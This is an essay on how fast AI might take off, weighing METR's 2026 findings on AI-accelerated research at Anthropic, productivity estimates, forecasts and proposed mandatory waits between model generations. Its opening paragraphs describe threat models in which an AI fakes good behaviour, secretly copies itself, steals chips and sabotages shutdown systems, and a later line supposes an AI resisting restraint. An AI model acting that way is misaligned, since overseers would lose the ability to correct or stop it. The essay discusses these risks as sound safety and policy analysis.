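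An AI might not need anyone to build anything before it got away. In one of the sketches he gave during the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky described an AI that secretly sets up a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, steals chips for it to run on, and reaches superintelligence there. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly warn that by the time people discovered an AI had been faking good behaviour, it might have made many copies of itself and sabotaged the systems for shutting it down. People could still turn off the power. But they would have to find every copy, or else switch off a large part of the world's computers, and people depend on those too. (Yudkowsky also observed in 2013 that a uranium pile, unlike an AI, doesn't try to push the control rod back out.)

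The scenario of an AI secretly copying itself and improving is less convincing if AI progress needs a lot of computing power. A copy can run on far fewer chips than were used to train it, but to improve itself it would need many more for experiments, and somebody might notice tens of thousands of stolen chips in use. The shortage of chips and power would then slow the AI's growth and also make it harder to hide. This protection mostly disappears if software can improve a lot on little hardware.

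Being able to see robot factories from space may not help much either, because most people would welcome them. Binder expects heavy investment in robots once AI can run them. He thinks a country that refused them would fall far behind any neighbour that didn't, so someone would always accept them. Without any scheming by the AI, people would then spend the years in which it needed human labour building the robots to replace that labour.

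Yudkowsky suggested comparing the speed of events with how quickly governments and individuals react. Governments take weeks or months, and individuals take seconds or minutes. A government that was paying attention could keep up with everything in the construction figures and in Binder's model. An AI copying itself from one data centre to another could move faster than either governments or individuals can react, and it wouldn't have to wait for new electrical transformers.

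## How far AI research still depends on people

AI companies hope to replace the researchers who design the next model long before robots replace the much larger group of people who build chips and power stations. As long as research still needs human researchers, AI stays in the middle range that Yudkowsky thought so unlikely. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is in that range now and is speeding up.

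The most detailed evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the METR staff on the project now believe that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They attribute most of the speed-up to AI.

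METR had reasons not to expect a marked acceleration in progress. Ideas get harder to find, and progress has relied on ever more computing power, so such an acceleration would normally need a remarkable increase in something else. METR is confident that computing power for training did not grow unusually fast.

People still run AI research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and makes few contributions entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

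### How METR measured the rate

Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into one index, its own version of Epoch's. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each gain of about five points on Epoch's index has accompanied a doubling in the length of task a model can complete. If the index rises twice as fast, task lengths double twice as often.

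Much of the evidence for this comes from models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still believe there was one jump, with the model Mythos, and no change in the rate of progress. The evidence looked roughly like this in the spring, when Benjamin Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell.

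The ratio also depends on the earlier rate, which METR warns may have been unusually low. If Anthropic had been progressing a quarter more slowly than it normally could, the real speed-up would be about 1.4. Naam thinks much of the public acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR also worries that the index covers tasks a computer can mark, and progress on messier work may have sped up less.

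METR's estimate could also be too low. Some of the growth rates it saw had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a model had become.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic took a report of about a hundred pages and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. METR did say that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Goetz hoped a slow approach would give people years of warning, but they get less warning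 if they hear about each stage months late and without the details.

### Why twice the pace isn't half the work

The pace of research can double without AI doing half the work. AI would be doing half at the crossover point if human and AI effort simply added together and AI caused the whole increase. In practice, AI's share of the work can be very different from the share implied by the overall pace.

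The share of research work that AI does is a misleading measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI made every researcher twice as fast at every task, the pace would double, although AI wouldn't have taken over any task. If it instead did nine-tenths of the work instantly, the pace would rise at least tenfold. The share also misleads because a company with AI chooses different work, as a reader of Redwood Research's blog pointed out. It may run a hundred small analyses that nobody would have bothered with before, which raises AI's share of the work much more than it speeds up progress.

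Extra research labour also needs chips to run its experiments. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, labour must grow fourfold to double the pace of research on the same compute. Under these assumptions, AI could already be contributing far more labour than people do.

The published figures for AI's help vary enormously, mainly because they measure different things.

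| What someone measured or estimated | Speed-up | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity | about 12 | October 2026 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 | spring 2026 |
| Output of an Anthropic researcher, by Kwa's calculation | more than 2 | spring 2026 |
| Rise in Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 | since October 2025 |
| Value of AI help in staff hours, by Redwood Research's estimate | about 1.55 | spring 2026 |

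The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on the company's chat system. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats it as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure for code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

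In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated what eight times the code would imply. He assumed that each line was as useful as before, and every standard economic model he tried gave more than a twofold gain per researcher. In one formula, if coding has a weight of one third, eight times the code doubles the output, because the cube root of eight is two. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

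Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a stricter test of such claims. AI has made a company's employees four times as productive if the company values it as much as having every employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings. The author thought a fourfold gain very unlikely and, in the version on the forum LessWrong, guessed a factor of 1.55.

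### What changed for programmers

A randomised trial gives good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks from their own projects, some with AI and some without. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

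METR ran another trial with newer tools. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), it thought AI was probably speeding developers up, but the trial no longer gave a reliable estimate of how much. Many developers didn't want to work without AI, so they kept some tasks out of the experiment, probably the ones where AI helped most. METR therefore lost its best way of measuring the effect just as the effect became large enough to matter. According to METR's *Notes*, one replacement it considered was a study of 5,305 coding-agent sessions by its own staff, which could put an upper limit on the gain.

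An AI can speed up programming without being able to do research. METR tested research ability more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared what people and AIs spend on further gains. Each 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500, and they spend most of that time on ideas that fail.

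METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a training-speed record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing. Of the newer models, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. These are small gains on a program that people had already improved 78 times, and stronger models have come out since. But in less than a year AI had gone from useless at this contest to competitive with people on small budgets. People still did better on large budgets.

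### Two records of acceleration

OpenAI's figures for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, show a much sharper change than Anthropic's index. METR calculates that the prediction error, or loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. OpenAI measures this loss on its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, compared with 0.76 for the model behind the mathematical results. These scores are logarithms, and if they are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was about as unsure of the next fragment as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for the mathematics model.

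The sevenfold figure doesn't show that AI progress as a whole became seven times faster, because it compares a rapid fall in the loss with a period when OpenAI was improving its models in ways that didn't lower it. As thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models still improved greatly because OpenAI taught them to reason at length. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on.

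OpenAI credits most of the fall to its earlier investments, but Pachocki says AI has also contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, because people in his field have often missed simple ideas for years. He acknowledges, however, that the field relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

In its April 2026 test, Epoch AI found that progress sped up with the reasoning models of 2024, before AI did much research. The only measure without a speed-up was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming problems that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Companies haven't concentrated their recent training on such problems, which may be why progress on them stayed on its earlier linear trend.

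Together, these records show progress speeding up at least twice. The first speedup came from a new method, and a self-improving AI isn't needed to explain it. The second came from a combination of causes that nobody outside the companies can fully separate, though AI's help is probably large, at least at Anthropic.

### Sixteen minutes at a time

Naam argues that tests like these give a very misleading picture of what AI can do. METR's chart of task lengths shows Claude Mythos Preview completing tasks that take a person about four hours, with an 80% success rate. Some forecasters have since used capability scores to extend the chart to tasks of 30 or 40 hours. But using data OpenAI and Google have published on their researchers' everyday use of AI, Naam calculates that the task length for 80% success is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure would be even lower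 if he had not raised it to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

METR's task lengths describe how long a capable programmer would need, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. That explains only part of the gap, because Naam finds that estimates based on capability scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. As he acknowledges, a 100-fold gap would be only seven doublings, so steady exponential growth would close it fairly soon. His more serious claim is that the gap is widening. Between June and October, the tasks that AI could do reliably at OpenAI lengthened much more slowly than forecast.

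As AI gets better, researchers give it harder problems, which may account for some of that slowness. A 16-minute task in October may be more difficult than one in June. Naam's comparison can't easily correct for this, but the effect is unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold.

Naam's data and METR's doubling can both be right. An eight-hour day contains thirty 16-minute tasks. If an AI working alone has an 80% chance of succeeding at each, and a single failure spoils the day's work, it would get through the day about once in 800 attempts. If a researcher checked each result and asked for another try after a failure, the same AI could save that person hours. So AI can double a research team's pace while being far too unreliable to replace the team. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence of how much AI still needs people than of how slowly the two are progressing together.

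They do weaken forecasts that simply extend the test results. An AI working unsupervised for a month needs to notice and repair its own mistakes, and success on well-defined tests may not show whether it can.

### Forecasts of when people leave the loop

The AI Futures Project has tried to forecast when AI will reach milestones such as the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it to write code. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update changed little.

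In the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat the top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

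These forecasters are experienced, but their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The forecast therefore gives no separate reason to believe in a fast takeoff to anyone already persuaded by the doubling at Anthropic. Nine months earlier, a deliberately simple model by Kwa put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. The two predicted dates are five years apart, enough time for a government to pass a law and see whether it works.

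### Waiting on purpose

The forecasts for 2027 apply only if nobody slows down on purpose. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

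On 30 November Amodei proposed a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a model much more capable than its predecessors could help build the next ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that safety research would be exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the wait to a reactor's control rod, and that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new models.

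A rough calculation shows what such a wait could do. Suppose an AI left to itself would double its efficiency in six months, then in three, then in six weeks and so on, as in Christiano's version of the takeoff. Suppose also that each doubling needs a new model, which must wait, and that nothing improves during the wait.

| Wait for each new model | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
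| None | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 14 days | 14 months | 17 months | 21 months |
| 60 days | 21 months | 32 months | 51 months |
| 90 days | 26 months | 42 months | 71 months |

With any wait, the doubling time can never be shorter than the wait itself, so hyperbolic growth becomes nearly exponential. With a 60-day wait, ten doublings take almost three years, which could plausibly give people time to study each model before it built another.

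The real effect would be smaller because older models would keep working during the wait, and smaller still if each generation brought a bigger gain than the last. Four generations a year is a comfortable pace if each is twice as good as the one before, but not if each is a thousand times as good. A company might also avoid the wait by improving an existing model with better tools or more practice instead of producing a new one.

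Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI. Such a limit could stop progress entirely for a time, whereas Amodei's wait only spaces it out. Microsoft has already measured one of its models on OpenAI's test, so at least some companies could compare their results. Amodei also wants thresholds, based on what a model can do, but he hasn't proposed any numbers.

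Some AI companies have begun to slow down a little voluntarily. Anthropic delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. These delays show that people can choose to hold up AI progress, but not that they can do so for long against competition. Amodei says that voluntary measures aren't enough.

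Amodei's call for an AI slowdown draws objections from both directions. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei worries about the motives of AI but not those of the officials who would control the off switch, and that the biggest companies would get to write the rules meant for them. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful to control, and safety experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* think waiting would not stop the most dangerous advances. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages the race by taking part in it.

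The hardest objection to answer is that somebody else may not wait. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If American companies waited 60 to 90 days for each generation and Chinese companies otherwise matched their pace, the lead would disappear after two to six generations. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump and China both rejected the September proposal. A worldwide wait would avoid the problem, but governments would have to agree to it and then check that companies weren't using new models in secret.

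Yudkowsky's 2013 model left out deliberate slowing. His choice between "bottleneck" and "breakthrough" assumes that people neither help nor restrain the AI. If people did restrain it, an AI that would otherwise go FOOM could be held in the middle range for years, much as an engineer holds a reactor at a steady power that it would never keep by chance. How long it stayed there would depend on whether people could agree on a limit and enforce it against an AI that might resist.

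Restraint has to start while growth is still slow, as it did with Fermi's pile. But keeping AI out of research altogether would also be dangerous, because the unused ability Christiano warned about would build up.

### What each side predicted

The gradualists can claim the clearest success. Christiano expected AI to make researchers somewhat faster well before it could replace them, and METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work while people were still in charge. Earlier in 2026, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, the stage Christiano kept asking Yudkowsky to imagine.

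Yudkowsky had said that a fairly smooth climb to average human ability would count against him to some degree. It does, but only slightly, because his main claim is about an AI that can sustain its own improvement. He was closer to right about suddenness. OpenAI's loss fell smoothly enough to plot, but the mathematical results came suddenly once the loss reached 0.76. When the figures appeared, he remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which point on the scale.

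Naam's short tasks and the straight line on WeirdML give some support to those who expect decades of bottlenecks. Reed's version of this view fits the evidence best, since he expected rapid progress where AI can practise and check its answers, and METR's doubling applies to tasks of that kind. The doubling is evidence against the view that scarce compute and harder ideas would prevent any acceleration. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within twelve months, but it isn't confident of that conclusion and changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times during the study.

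Goetz predicted that people would spend years improving AI before it could do without them. Eighteen years later, people are still doing that work. Every position in the debate is consistent with this, and with a year or two in which people and AI together work at double the old pace. That pattern could be the early part of hyperbolic growth, exponential growth boosted by a better tool, or a growth spurt that will end when the easily automated work runs out.
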